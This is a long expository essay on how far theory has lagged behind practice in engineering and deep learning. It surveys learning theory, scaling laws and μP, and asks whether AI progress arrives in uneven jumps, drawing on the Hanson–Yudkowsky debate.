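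Mathematicians could already calculate the flow of a fluid without friction, but their equations implied that a body moving steadily through it would meet no resistance. In 1904, Ludwig Prandtl showed that friction in air matters mainly in a thin layer next to the body's surface, now called the boundary layer. Engineers could then use the frictionless equations everywhere else.

The Wrights used none of this work. They tested some 200 small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel in 1901, and found that a standard figure for air pressure, dating back to Smeaton, was about 50 per cent too high. In about 1918, Prandtl's group produced a theory that designers could use to calculate the lift and drag of a whole wing. LeCun's "largely" is fair if the theory has to be useful to designers, but in that case the lag was about 15 years, not a century.

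People built and improved ships for thousands of years before anyone wrote down the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in the nineteenth century, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*. Aircraft designers benefited from this earlier work on fluid flow, so part of the theory of flight was already old when the Wright brothers first flew.

### Telegraphs and information theory

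Commercial electric telegraphs date from 1837, and Claude Shannon published his theory of communication in 1948, 111 years later. Like Carnot, he found a limit that holds whatever the design of the machine. The largest number of bits (yes-or-no choices) that a noisy channel can carry each second is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the range of frequencies it carries and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by that of the noise. A telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits a second. Shannon proved that suitable coding can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below the limit. Before that, engineers generally assumed that they could reduce errors further only by sending more slowly or using more power. They had a target but not the method, and practical codes that came close to the limit appeared only in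 1993.

Engineers did have some theory for part of those 111 years, however. Trial and error was a poor way to design undersea cables, because each trial could mean laying one across an ocean. In 1855 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that signals in an undersea cable blur together, and that doubling the cable's length quadruples the delay. The first transatlantic cable, laid in 1858, failed within weeks after its electrician applied very high voltages, contrary to Thomson's approach of using weak currents and a sensitive detector. The successful cable of 1866 followed Thomson's ideas much more closely.

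Whether radio came before its theory depends on which theory is meant. James Clerk Maxwell's equations of 1865 implied that electromagnetic waves could travel through space, 30 years before Guglielmo Marconi used such waves to send messages. The computer, LeCun's last example, also came after its basic theory, which Turing developed.

### Lasers and nuclear reactors

Lasers depend on stimulated emission, an effect that Albert Einstein described in 1917. If light of the right frequency strikes an atom that already has extra energy, the atom can release that energy as more light of the same frequency, travelling in the same direction. In ordinary matter, most atoms are in their lower energy state and absorb such light, so the beam gets weaker. Amplifying the beam requires having more atoms in the higher state than in the lower one.

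Charles Townes and two colleagues amplified microwaves by stimulated emission in 1954, in a device they called a maser. Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960. The 37 years between Einstein's 1917 description of stimulated emission and the maser were an implementation lag, as with the Higgs particle. Physicists knew the principle, but building a maser required experience with microwave equipment, much of it gained from wartime radar, and someone who wanted such an amplifier.

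Theory also came before the first nuclear reactor, but by only about three years. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann unexpectedly found that uranium struck by neutrons produced much lighter elements. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained within weeks that the nucleus was splitting, and by September 1939 Niels Bohr and John Wheeler had published a detailed theory. A reactor keeps going if the neutrons from each round of splitting cause at least as many splittings in the next. Enrico Fermi's group measured neutrons in a series of smaller piles of uranium and graphite to work out how large a self-sustaining pile had to be. Their pile in Chicago started up in December 1942.

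### Why some theories took so long

A negative lag in the table means that the theory came first.

| Machine or method, and starting date | Theory, and date of publication | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Carnot's limit, 1824 | 112 |
| Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Clausius's corrected theory, 1850 | 138 |
| Spectacles, about 1290 | Kepler's account of lenses, 1611 | about 320 |
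| Telescope, 1608 | Kepler's account of lenses, 1611 | 3 |
| Wright brothers' flight, 1903 | Kutta's theory of lift, 1902 | −1 |
| Wright brothers' flight, 1903 | Prandtl's boundary layer, 1904 | 1 |
| Wright brothers' flight, 1903 | Prandtl's theory of whole wings, 1918 | 15 |
| Commercial telegraph, 1837 | Shannon's theory, 1948 | 111 |
| Marconi's radio, 1895 | Maxwell's equations, 1865 | −30 |
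| General-purpose electronic computer, 1945 | Turing's universal machine, 1936 | −9 |
| Maser, 1954 | Einstein's stimulated emission, 1917 | −37 |
| Laser, 1960 | Einstein's stimulated emission, 1917 | −43 |
| Chicago reactor, 1942 | Bohr and Wheeler's theory of fission, 1939 | −3 |

LeCun's "almost always" is too strong. Steam engines and the telegraph fit his claim well, but the telescope and the aeroplane had useful theories within about 15 years, and computers had one before they were built. His explanation is also incomplete. Practical importance may have drawn Kepler and Prandtl to their subjects, but steam engines were important to British mining long before Carnot's theory.

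Theory came quickly when the mathematics and measurements it needed already existed. Kepler had geometry and a good enough rule for refraction, and Prandtl had equations for fluids. Clausius needed Joule's measurements of how much work is equivalent to a given amount of heat, which nobody had in 1712. Shannon's theory is harder to explain this way, because much of the probability theory he needed was old by 1900. But telegraph engineers still lacked a way to measure information. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, at the Bell companies, began to develop one in the 1920s by counting the possible messages and ignoring their meaning.

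The other difference is whether people could improve a machine in small steps without a theory. A bad steam engine still pumps some water, so an engineer can compare it with a slightly better one and keep the improvement. Engineers can develop such machines a long way before anyone has a theory of them. A laser with too few energised atoms produces no beam, and a nuclear pile with too little uranium cannot sustain a reaction. Without a theory, there would have been little reason to keep enlarging the pile. Machines like these, which do nothing useful below a threshold, usually need the theory first.

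These cases can't give an average lag, because LeCun picked his examples to make a point, and the laser and the reactor were added as counterexamples. The table also leaves out methods that still lack a theory. Doctors have used general anaesthesia since the 1840s, and researchers still don't fully agree on how the drugs cause unconsciousness, a lag of about 180 years so far.

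## How far the theory of deep learning has got

People can improve neural networks in small steps without a theory, as they did steam engines. But the researchers who trained networks with backpropagation in 1986 already had a general theory of learning from examples, while Newcomen built his steam engine without a comparable theory. The theory of learning worked well for small models but was not useful for large ones. Theorists have since developed several partial theories, each covering one aspect of deep learning.

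### Classical learning theory

A program that learns from examples may do well on those examples and badly on new ones. The difference between the two error rates is the generalisation gap. In 1971 the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published an upper limit on this gap that depends on the number of examples and the richness of the class of models the program chooses from. In 1984 Leslie Valiant of Harvard added the condition that the program must also find a good model in a reasonable amount of computing time.

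The simplest limit of this kind applies to a choice among N models. With n examples drawn at random, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the gap for every model is no more than

√[(ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

The more models a program can choose from, the more likely it is that a useless one will fit the training examples by chance and be chosen. Similarly, a fair coin is very unlikely to come up heads 70 times in 100 tosses, but if a million people each toss a coin 100 times, some of them will probably get 70 heads. Having more training examples makes such chance fits rarer.

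Suppose each model has 10 weights, each stored in 32 bits. There are 2^320 possible models, so ln N is about 222. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 4.7 percentage points. If the chosen model gets 10 per cent of its training examples wrong, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that its error rate on new examples is below 15 per cent.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis also covered classes with infinitely many models. They replaced the number of models with what is now called the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the models can label in every possible way. A straight line can divide the three corners of a triangle into any two groups, but every set of four points has some grouping that no line can produce. With the corners of a square, for example, no line can separate one diagonally opposite pair from the other, which is the "exclusive or" problem. A perceptron with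 two inputs divides points with a straight line, so its VC dimension is three.

This theory also led to the support vector machine, which Vapnik and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, about 20 years after the theory. The method finds the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. It was one of the leading methods in machine learning until deep learning overtook it.

For large networks the theory gave no useful limit. With 1.65 million weights in place of 10, the formula limits the gap to about 1,900 percentage points, when no gap can exceed 100, so it cannot predict whether such a network will fail. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes cautious optimism in early 2016 that a better measure of richness would solve the problem. One group of researchers had tried the size of a network's weights. Another had tried stability,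 meaning how little removing one training example changes a trained network's errors.

### Networks that memorise random labels

A simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that most of these measures could not work. It used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs, and gave each of the 50,000 training images a random label. The labels then had no relation to the images, so Zhang and colleagues expected training to fail or at least slow down sharply. But a network with 1.65 million weights learned every random label, with unchanged settings and only somewhat more training.

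| Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 86% | 14 |
| Random | 100% | 10% | 90 |

The network could also memorise labels for images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95 per cent of the labels when they were assigned at random.

The same network and training procedure produced both gaps in the table. An upper limit on the gap that depends only on the network and the procedure must therefore be the same in both cases, and it must be at least 90 points to hold for the random labels. Such a limit can't explain why the gap was only 14 points with the true labels.

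One of the classical measures, Rademacher complexity, comes close to being this experiment written as a definition. For labels of +1 and −1, it is the average, over random labellings, of

(labels the best model gets right − labels it gets wrong) / n

If the best model in a class can match 75 of 100 random labels, the score is 0.5. A network that can match all 100 scores 1, the maximum, which makes the limit on its error trivial. Stability had the same weakness, because its standard definition ignores the labels. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, who both worked on the experiment, had proposed a limit based on stability the year before.

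Many researchers had credited neural networks' ability to generalise to regularisation, a group of techniques that discourage a model from fitting accidental patterns. Zhang and colleagues switched off the two they were using on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on new images fell only from 89 to 86 per cent. Regularisation helps, but it isn't the main reason these networks do so well on new data.

The experiment did not rule out every limit on the gap. A commenter on the LessWrong essay pointed out that a 2014 textbook already covered methods that give each model its own limit, tighter for simpler models. On this view, training tends to find simple models when the labels have a pattern, and theorists have to work out what "simple" should mean. Zhang and colleagues showed that for linear models, the usual training method picks the perfect fit with the smallest weights. But they also found a case with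 handwritten digits where a model with larger weights made fewer errors on new images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the result as a puzzle ten years later.

### Infinitely wide networks

In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that a network becomes easier to analyse as its layers get wider, that is, contain more units. Suppose the output is the sum of n units, each scaled down by 1/√n. To change the output by 1, each unit has to change by only 1/√n (since n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1), which is 0.01 with 10,000 units and 0.001 with a million. In an infinitely wide network the weights hardly change during training, so the output changes almost in proportion to the changes in the weights. Theorists can then calculate what the trained network will answer, and how well it will do on new examples, without training it.

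The same simplification makes this theory a poor description of most real networks. If the weights hardly move, the network keeps the random internal features it started with, but deep learning works largely by learning useful ones. Simon, Kunin and colleagues note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that the theory often overestimates how many examples a real network needs.

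Several groups found a better limit at about the same time by scaling each of the network's n units by 1/n instead of 1/√n. To change the output by 1, each unit then has to change by 1, however many there are, so features can develop even in an infinitely wide network. Theorists call training "lazy" under the 1/√n scaling and "rich" under the 1/n scaling. Rich training is closer to practice, but its equations are much harder to solve.

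### Double descent

Classical theory suggested that a model should be large enough to capture the pattern in its data but not so large that it also captures the noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new examples first falls, then rises to a peak where the model is just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again as the model keeps growing.

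The effect appears even in linear regression, where theorists can calculate it. With p weights, n examples and random inputs, noise in the training labels adds an error of about p/(n − p) times the noise variance if p is smaller than n, and about n/(p − n) times the noise variance if p is larger.

| Weights, with 1,000 examples | Added error, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1 |
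| 900 | 9 |
| 1,100 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 |

If a model has 1,000 weights, only one setting of them fits 1,000 noisy examples exactly, and it usually requires extreme values. If the model has 10,000 weights, infinitely many settings fit, and training finds the one with the smallest weights. But 1,000 examples are too few to determine all 10,000 weights. This adds a different kind of error, so the total error isn't always lower than it was before the peak.

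Later in 2019 another group found double descent in modern deep networks, where it also appeared as training continued. It helps to explain why very large networks don't inevitably fit noise. But no one can calculate in advance where the peak will be for a particular deep network, or how far the error will fall afterwards. Good regularisation can also remove the peak. Nguyen counts double descent as an important insight that theorists have yet to turn into practical guidance. The observation had a long recognition lag, since physicists had found a similar peak in simple networks around 1990.

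### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an empirical formula for how a model's error falls as computation, data or model size grows. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known early ones for language models in January 2020. They measured error by the loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with

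L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model and the text became.

DeepMind's language model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs roughly the same computation, but its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. DeepMind trained this smaller model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

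The formula made a useful prediction but explained nothing, because all five of its numbers were fitted to experimental results. Fitted laws can also be wrong. Under Kaplan's version, a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow by about 3.2 times, so developers who followed the earlier rule had built models that were too large for their training text. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI refitted Hoffmann's data and got an exponent of about 0.37 for text instead of 0.28. Even with an accurate prediction of the loss, developers cannot tell which tasks the model will be able to do.

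Physics also had laws of this kind before it had theories to explain them. Kepler published his first laws of planetary motion in 1609, and Newton explained them in 1687. In deep learning, the equivalent of Newton's step would be to derive the exponents from something more basic.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have done this for small language models that are short of data. Their theory uses two properties of the text. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, in proportion to n^−β. Uncertainty about the next token also falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text, and the part that can still be removed shrinks in proportion to n^−γ. The exponent then follows in three steps:

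1. With P tokens of training text, random fluctuations in the counts are about 1/√P. A model can detect a link only if it is stronger than this.
2. The link at distance n is stronger than the fluctuations if n is less than about P^(1/2β), so this is how far back the model can usefully look.
3. Putting that distance into the rule for uncertainty gives a removable loss that falls as P^(−γ/2β).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, so the predicted exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or 0.185. With ten times as much text, a model should be able to look back 3.7 times as far, and its removable loss should fall by 35 per cent. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141, so the same increase in text should reduce removable loss by 28 per cent. The losses of the team's models closely matched both predictions over most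 of the range they tested.

There are far too many possible passages to obtain γ by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues measured it from the losses of trained models. Their prediction therefore wasn't quite made in advance. Different kinds of network gave nearly the same γ, which suggests that it is a property of the text. The test was also small. The models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, while the largest commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at a time.

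### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Before training a network, developers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. They can try many values on a small model, but not on one that costs millions of dollars to train, and the best value for a small model is often wrong for a large one.

In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu used the theory of infinitely wide networks to work out how the settings should change with width so that networks still learn features as they get wider. Their rules are called μP, short for "maximal update parametrization". With Adam, a common training method, the learning rate for the inner layers should be inversely proportional to their width. If 0.004 works best at a width of 256, the right value at a width of 4,096 is 0.00025.

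In 2022 Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned the settings on a model with 40 million weights and used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took about 7 per cent as much compute as the full training run. Like Carnot's theory, μP gives engineers practical advice that would be expensive to find by trial and error. Its main gap is that the mathematics strictly applies only as width goes to infinity, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why the rules work so well at ordinary widths. The original rules also don't cover longer training or more data.

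### The case for "learning mechanics"

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues, a group of fourteen researchers, argued that such results are the beginnings of a single theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would use averages over many weights and examples to describe how a network changes during training, much as physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature. They give five lines of evidence:

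- simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly;
- limits that make networks simpler, such as infinite width;
- simple empirical laws, such as scaling laws;
- theories of how training settings work, such as μP;
- patterns that recur across different networks, data and tasks.

One of the empirical laws concerns curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the error changes as the weights move. If the error is a simple bowl with curvature s, a training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. With η = 0.01 and a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but ends closer to it. With a curvature of 210, the factor is −1.1, and each step ends further away. Steps move away from the bottom whenever the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 200 here. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when a network trains on all its data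 at every step, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Theorists have since explained why it stops at that value, but not why it rises in ordinary networks.

The recurring patterns are harder to interpret. For example, image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures if they are trained on the same data and start from the same random noise. If very different networks do the same thing, the explanation should not depend on the details of any one of them. But the evidence that networks also develop similar internal features depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge.

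They also list ten open problems that they expect such a theory to solve within a decade. These include predicting scaling exponents, describing natural data mathematically, defining what a "feature" is, and explaining why some training methods work better than others. They acknowledge that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning".

One objection is that capable people have looked for such a theory for decades without finding it. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, that the field has attracted many more researchers from other sciences, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. The first reply is the strongest, because nobody could have studied scaling laws or μP on the networks of 1990. Researchers can also record every weight and repeat any experiment, which few other sciences allow. The comparison with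 other sciences shows only that failure so far isn't decisive, because a field that will never find a theory would look the same at this stage.

### Doubts about usefulness and scope

*Quick paper review there will be a scientific theory of deep*, another LessWrong post, makes the most direct criticism, which is that most of this work explains results experimenters already knew. That is a fair description of double descent, scaling laws and the curvature result. The reviewer accepts μP as an exception, but adds that people could have found its rules by experiment or with much simpler mathematics. A simpler derivation wouldn't make μP less useful, but it would weaken the case for the more elaborate theory. The reviewer also reports that deep-learning engineers say academic theory of this kind has not helped them with large language models. This evidence is informal and the engineers are unnamed,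 but it agrees with what Simon and colleagues themselves say about daily practice.

The proposed theory is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It would not show which procedure a particular network has learned, so an inspector couldn't use it to determine whether that network is safe. Simon and colleagues leave such questions to mechanistic interpretability, a neighbouring field that studies the inner workings of trained networks. They compare their theory to physics and interpretability to biology.

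One commenter on the review thinks theorists are focusing on the wrong problem. The commenter argues that the theory of training is already sophisticated but explains little about the largest models, which suggests that the missing part is a theory of data. The random-label experiment partly supports this, because changing only the labels turned a network that generalised into one that didn't. But the reviewer replies that the learning method matters too, since a rock would learn nothing from the same data. Simon and colleagues think the field needs both kinds of theory.

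A commenter on the essay about Zhang's experiment compared deep learning theory to physics before the Second World War, which had many of the right tools but could not yet fully explain the Sun. The essay's writer replied that physicists of the time already knew what the Sun was made of and where its energy came from, whereas deep learning has only a rudimentary account of how training produces a capable system. Its scaling laws are more like the known relationships between a star's mass, brightness and temperature. After further reading, the writer became slightly more optimistic, mainly about the theory of "rich" wide networks.

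Nguyen, writing three months after Simon and colleagues, cites their paper as a sign that a theory may be emerging. He also regards wide-network theory and scaling laws as two of the few frameworks that make predictions well beyond the cases they came from. But he points out that existing theory often can't predict when a network will fail on unfamiliar inputs, and that changes to a photograph too small for a person to see can still make a network misclassify it. He also thinks scaling has reduced the need for explanations, because developers can improve a model they don't understand by adding data and computation. LeCun argued that practical importance draws theorists to a subject, but practical success also gives companies less reason to wait for a theory.

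A good test of deep learning theory would be whether it can predict a scaling exponent before anyone measures it. Theorists would publish the exponent they expect for a new body of text, and only then train models on it. To rule out a lucky guess, the method would have to work for several kinds of data and at commercial scale. Cagnetta and colleagues have come closest so far, but they still have to train a model to get one of their two inputs. They also suggest that the statistics of a dataset may limit how fast any language model can learn from it. If that limit held for every design, it would resemble Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines. However, it may not hold for every design, because some of the same researchers found in earlier work on artificial data that convolutional networks could learn faster than this theory allows.

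### Forty years or fourteen

Deep learning still has no general theory, so we know only the minimum time by which its theory lags behind practice. As of 2026, that minimum was 40 years counting from the 1986 backpropagation paper, or 14 years counting from the 2012 ImageNet result.

| Machine or method | Theory | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope, 1608 | Kepler's account of lenses | 3 |
| Deep learning, from 2012 | None yet | more than 14 |
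| Wright brothers' flight, 1903 | Prandtl's theory of whole wings | 15 |
| Deep learning, from 1986 | None yet | more than 40 |
| Commercial telegraph, 1837 | Shannon's theory | 111 |
| Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Carnot's limit | 112 |
| General anaesthesia, 1840s | None yet | about 180 so far |

The 1986 date matches the older cases better. Newcomen's engine and the Wright brothers' aeroplane were also crude machines that others greatly improved, and nobody measures the theory lag for steam from Watt's engine. But 2012 is still a reasonable starting date for one question, why very large networks generalise, because few people had seen them do it before then.

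If a theory of one part of the system counts, the lag between invention and theory has already ended. The μP rules appeared 35 years after backpropagation and nine years after the ImageNet result. Similarly, Thomson's theory of undersea cables gave engineers a way to build one part of the telegraph system nearly a century before Shannon's general theory.

Forty years without a general theory is therefore not unusually long for a machine that people can improve by trial and error. Theory came quickly in older fields when the necessary mathematics and measurements already existed. Deep learning has excellent measurements but no good mathematical description of the language and images that networks learn from. Nguyen also raises the possibility that there is no short, understandable description of what a trained network does. In that case, we might never have a theory of any individual network,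 even if theorists find general laws of training.

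## Whether AI's advances arrive more unevenly

AI progress may be unusually lumpy, meaning that it comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones. One sign is that deep learning has lacked a general theory for at least 40 years, while attention, the transformer and step-by-step reasoning all appeared within eight years of one another. But random events also come in bursts separated by long gaps, so testing this idea requires comparing AI's record with what chance would produce.

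### What chance alone produces

Suppose a field has one breakthrough every ten years on average, and a breakthrough is equally likely at any time. The chance that a gap lasts longer than t years is then e^(−t/10). About 13.5 per cent of gaps (e^−2) exceed 20 years, while 18 per cent are shorter than two. In ten gaps, there is a 77 per cent chance that at least one exceeds 20 years. About 37 per cent of decades have no breakthrough, and 26 per cent have two or more. A historian could easily see golden ages and dark ages in such a record, even though the chance of a breakthrough was the same throughout.

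A simple measure of unevenness is the standard deviation of the gaps between advances (their typical distance from the average gap) divided by the average gap. This ratio is 0 for evenly spaced events and about 1 for a long record of randomly timed ones. A ratio well above 1 suggests bunching. With only a dozen or so events, random timing gives a ratio between roughly 0.6 and 1.3 about nine times in ten.

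### A list of AI's advances

The twelve advances below all changed what later researchers built on.

| Year | Advance | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Artificial neurons | |
| 1950 | Chess by searching through possible moves | 7 |
| 1956 | Reasoning with symbols, in the Logic Theorist | 6 |
| 1958 | The perceptron | 2 |
| 1970 | Backpropagation | 12 |
| 1980 | Convolutional networks | 10 |
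| 1985 | Bayesian networks, which reason with probabilities | 5 |
| 1988 | Temporal-difference learning, which improves predictions of future reward step by step | 3 |
| 1997 | Long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that can retain information over long sequences | 9 |
| 2014 | Attention | 17 |
| 2017 | The transformer | 3 |
| 2022 | Step-by-step reasoning in language models | 5 |

The average gap is 7.2 years and the ratio is 0.63, so these advances came slightly more regularly than random events usually do. However, the table dates backpropagation from Linnainmaa's thesis. Dating it from the 1986 paper instead leaves a 22-year gap after the perceptron and raises the ratio to 0.92, almost exactly what chance would produce.

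Adding recent ideas makes the record look more uneven. Good candidates are dropout (2012), generative adversarial networks (2014), residual connections and diffusion models (both 2015), learning from human ratings (2017) and scaling laws (2020). With these six included and backpropagation dated to 1986, the ratio is 1.28. All three ratios are within the range that chance would usually produce, so the dates are not good evidence that AI's ideas arrive more unevenly than random events.

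Other people's lists would give different gaps. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, dates the start of the field to Kurt Gödel's 1931 work on the limits of proof. His highlights include 1960s work by Ray Solomonoff on a general theory of prediction and by Ingo Rechenberg on artificial evolution, but not convolutional networks, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012. He also saw "few if any obvious fundamental algorithmic breakthroughs" in the 1990s and 2000s, although he had helped invent LSTM in 1997. *AI Generations* (2025) treats the 1950s to the 2010s as a single age of algorithmic innovation, which removes the gaps.

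People who choose highlights may also pick one or two from each era, which would make the gaps between advances look too even. A better test would measure how much each advance improved something, instead of asking someone which were important.

### How unevenly algorithms improve

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. Each family gives exact solutions to one problem, such as finding the shortest route through a network. The paper counts a new algorithm as an improvement only if its number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem. The average family had 1.44 such improvements after its first algorithm.

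Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average. For problems with a million items, the median improvement was 15 per cent a year. Hardware improved more smoothly, whereas Sherry and Thompson describe the gains in algorithms as "large, but infrequent".

One family of algorithms arranges items so that a program can find the most requested ones quickly. The obvious method takes exponential time, so it is impractical for large collections. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method whose step count grows with the cube of the number of items, or about a billion steps for 1,000 items. The same year, T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker reduced this to roughly 10,000 steps. Fifty years later, no exact method had a better rate of growth.

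However, the counting rule makes progress look more uneven than it is, because it ignores small gains. A hundred changes that each cut the running time by 5 per cent would make a program about 170 times as fast, but none of them would count. Sherry and Thompson also included only algorithms that guarantee exact answers. Deep learning offers no such guarantee, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

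Studies of whole programs found smoother progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 review by Katja Grace that covered chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of problem-solving software. Grace found that improvements tended to be incremental and formed fairly smooth curves over time. A chess program uses many algorithms and gains from many small adjustments, so a large improvement in one algorithm may make little difference to the program's overall performance. Grace also warned that people are more likely to measure areas where progress is fast.

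Earlier researchers had estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given performance by a factor of 22,000. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues replaced parts of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the newer parts had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTM to the transformer, improved it by a factor of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate effects.

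They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. The table extends this trend to the computation used for notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
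| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, each one's share of the total is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total gain. The transformer's share is ln 352 / ln 3,360, or 72%. On these figures, progress in language models was extremely uneven, with one design change accounting for most of it.

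The exact shares are uncertain because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million weights and LSTMs might do better with more careful tuning. Still, the top two changes accounted for most of the gain even when the researchers varied the measured difference in scaling by 25 per cent. A bigger problem is that the transformer combined attention from 2014 with residual connections from 2015 and several other recent methods, so the top row of the table adds together advances that arrived over several years.

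### Sudden jumps in technology

If ideas advance unevenly, performance might jump as well. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for jumps in 38 technological trends, including bridge spans, explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record has been rising by 2 units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years' progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

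Ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. The first nuclear weapons, for instance, matched about 7,000 years of earlier progress in the energy released per unit of weight. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump, and jumps accounted for an average of 14 per cent of a trend's total progress. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to jump, so the share for technology in general is probably lower.

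Neither of the two AI trends jumped ahead by even ten years' worth of progress. Chess ratings rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, and the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 was only a few years ahead of the previous trend in error rates. That trend was based on two years of results, so it is weak evidence that progress in image recognition was smooth. Two trends are also too few to compare AI with other fields.

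Many of the jumps involved no conceptual breakthrough. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any before it. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, apparently made it that big because he thought it was a good idea. Conversely, penicillin was a major discovery but did not cause a sudden fall in American deaths from syphilis. Deaths were already falling, partly because an earlier drug worked, though it was unpleasant to take.

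### Hanson's case for many small steps

The economist Robin Hanson argues that AI's advances arrive no more unevenly than those in other fields, because most of the value of innovation generally comes from many small improvements. If he is right, no AI team is likely to get far ahead of all the others through a single advance.

AI Impacts' *The Biggest Technological Leaps* also mentions reasons to expect AI to be different: software seems open to groundbreaking insights, nobody has to build a factory to use a new algorithm, and intelligence may have simple ingredients. The factory argument is weaker now that testing a new algorithm properly can require a large data centre.

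Hanson's main opponent has been Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he offered Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero as evidence. Earlier versions had used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned only by playing against itself. After three days, it was better than any human player. Yudkowsky thought this simpler design had made centuries of human Go knowledge unnecessary.

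Hanson replied that one very large earthquake should hardly change estimates of how earthquake sizes are distributed, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. This is a fair answer to a single example. Go is also an unusually favourable case, as Yudkowsky partly conceded, because its rules are fixed and a program can generate all the practice games it needs.

Hanson suggested testing the disagreement with citations. If AI were unusually lumpy, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of its citations. But once researchers divide citation counts by the average for the field and year, citations are spread across papers in nearly the same way in most disciplines. Hanson acknowledged that citations may depend on a paper's rank instead of the size of its advance, so the best paper in a dull year could get as large a share as a revolutionary one. Important work can also receive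 few citations for decades, as Linnainmaa's thesis did.

Language models give each side some support. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as an improvement on GPT-3 in many small ways, which fits Hanson's view. Gundlach and colleagues' results fit Yudkowsky's better, since the transformer is a fairly simple design and accounted for most of the improvement. But Google published the transformer, and OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and many others built on it, so a very large advance need not put one team far ahead. Hanson's conclusion could hold even if he is wrong about how lumpy AI's ideas are.

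### Funding collapses

The usual explanation for AI's quiet periods is that funders lost patience. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises. One of his main criticisms was that methods that solved small puzzles needed impossibly many steps on realistic problems. Britain then cut AI funding at all but a few universities, and American military funding for AI also fell.

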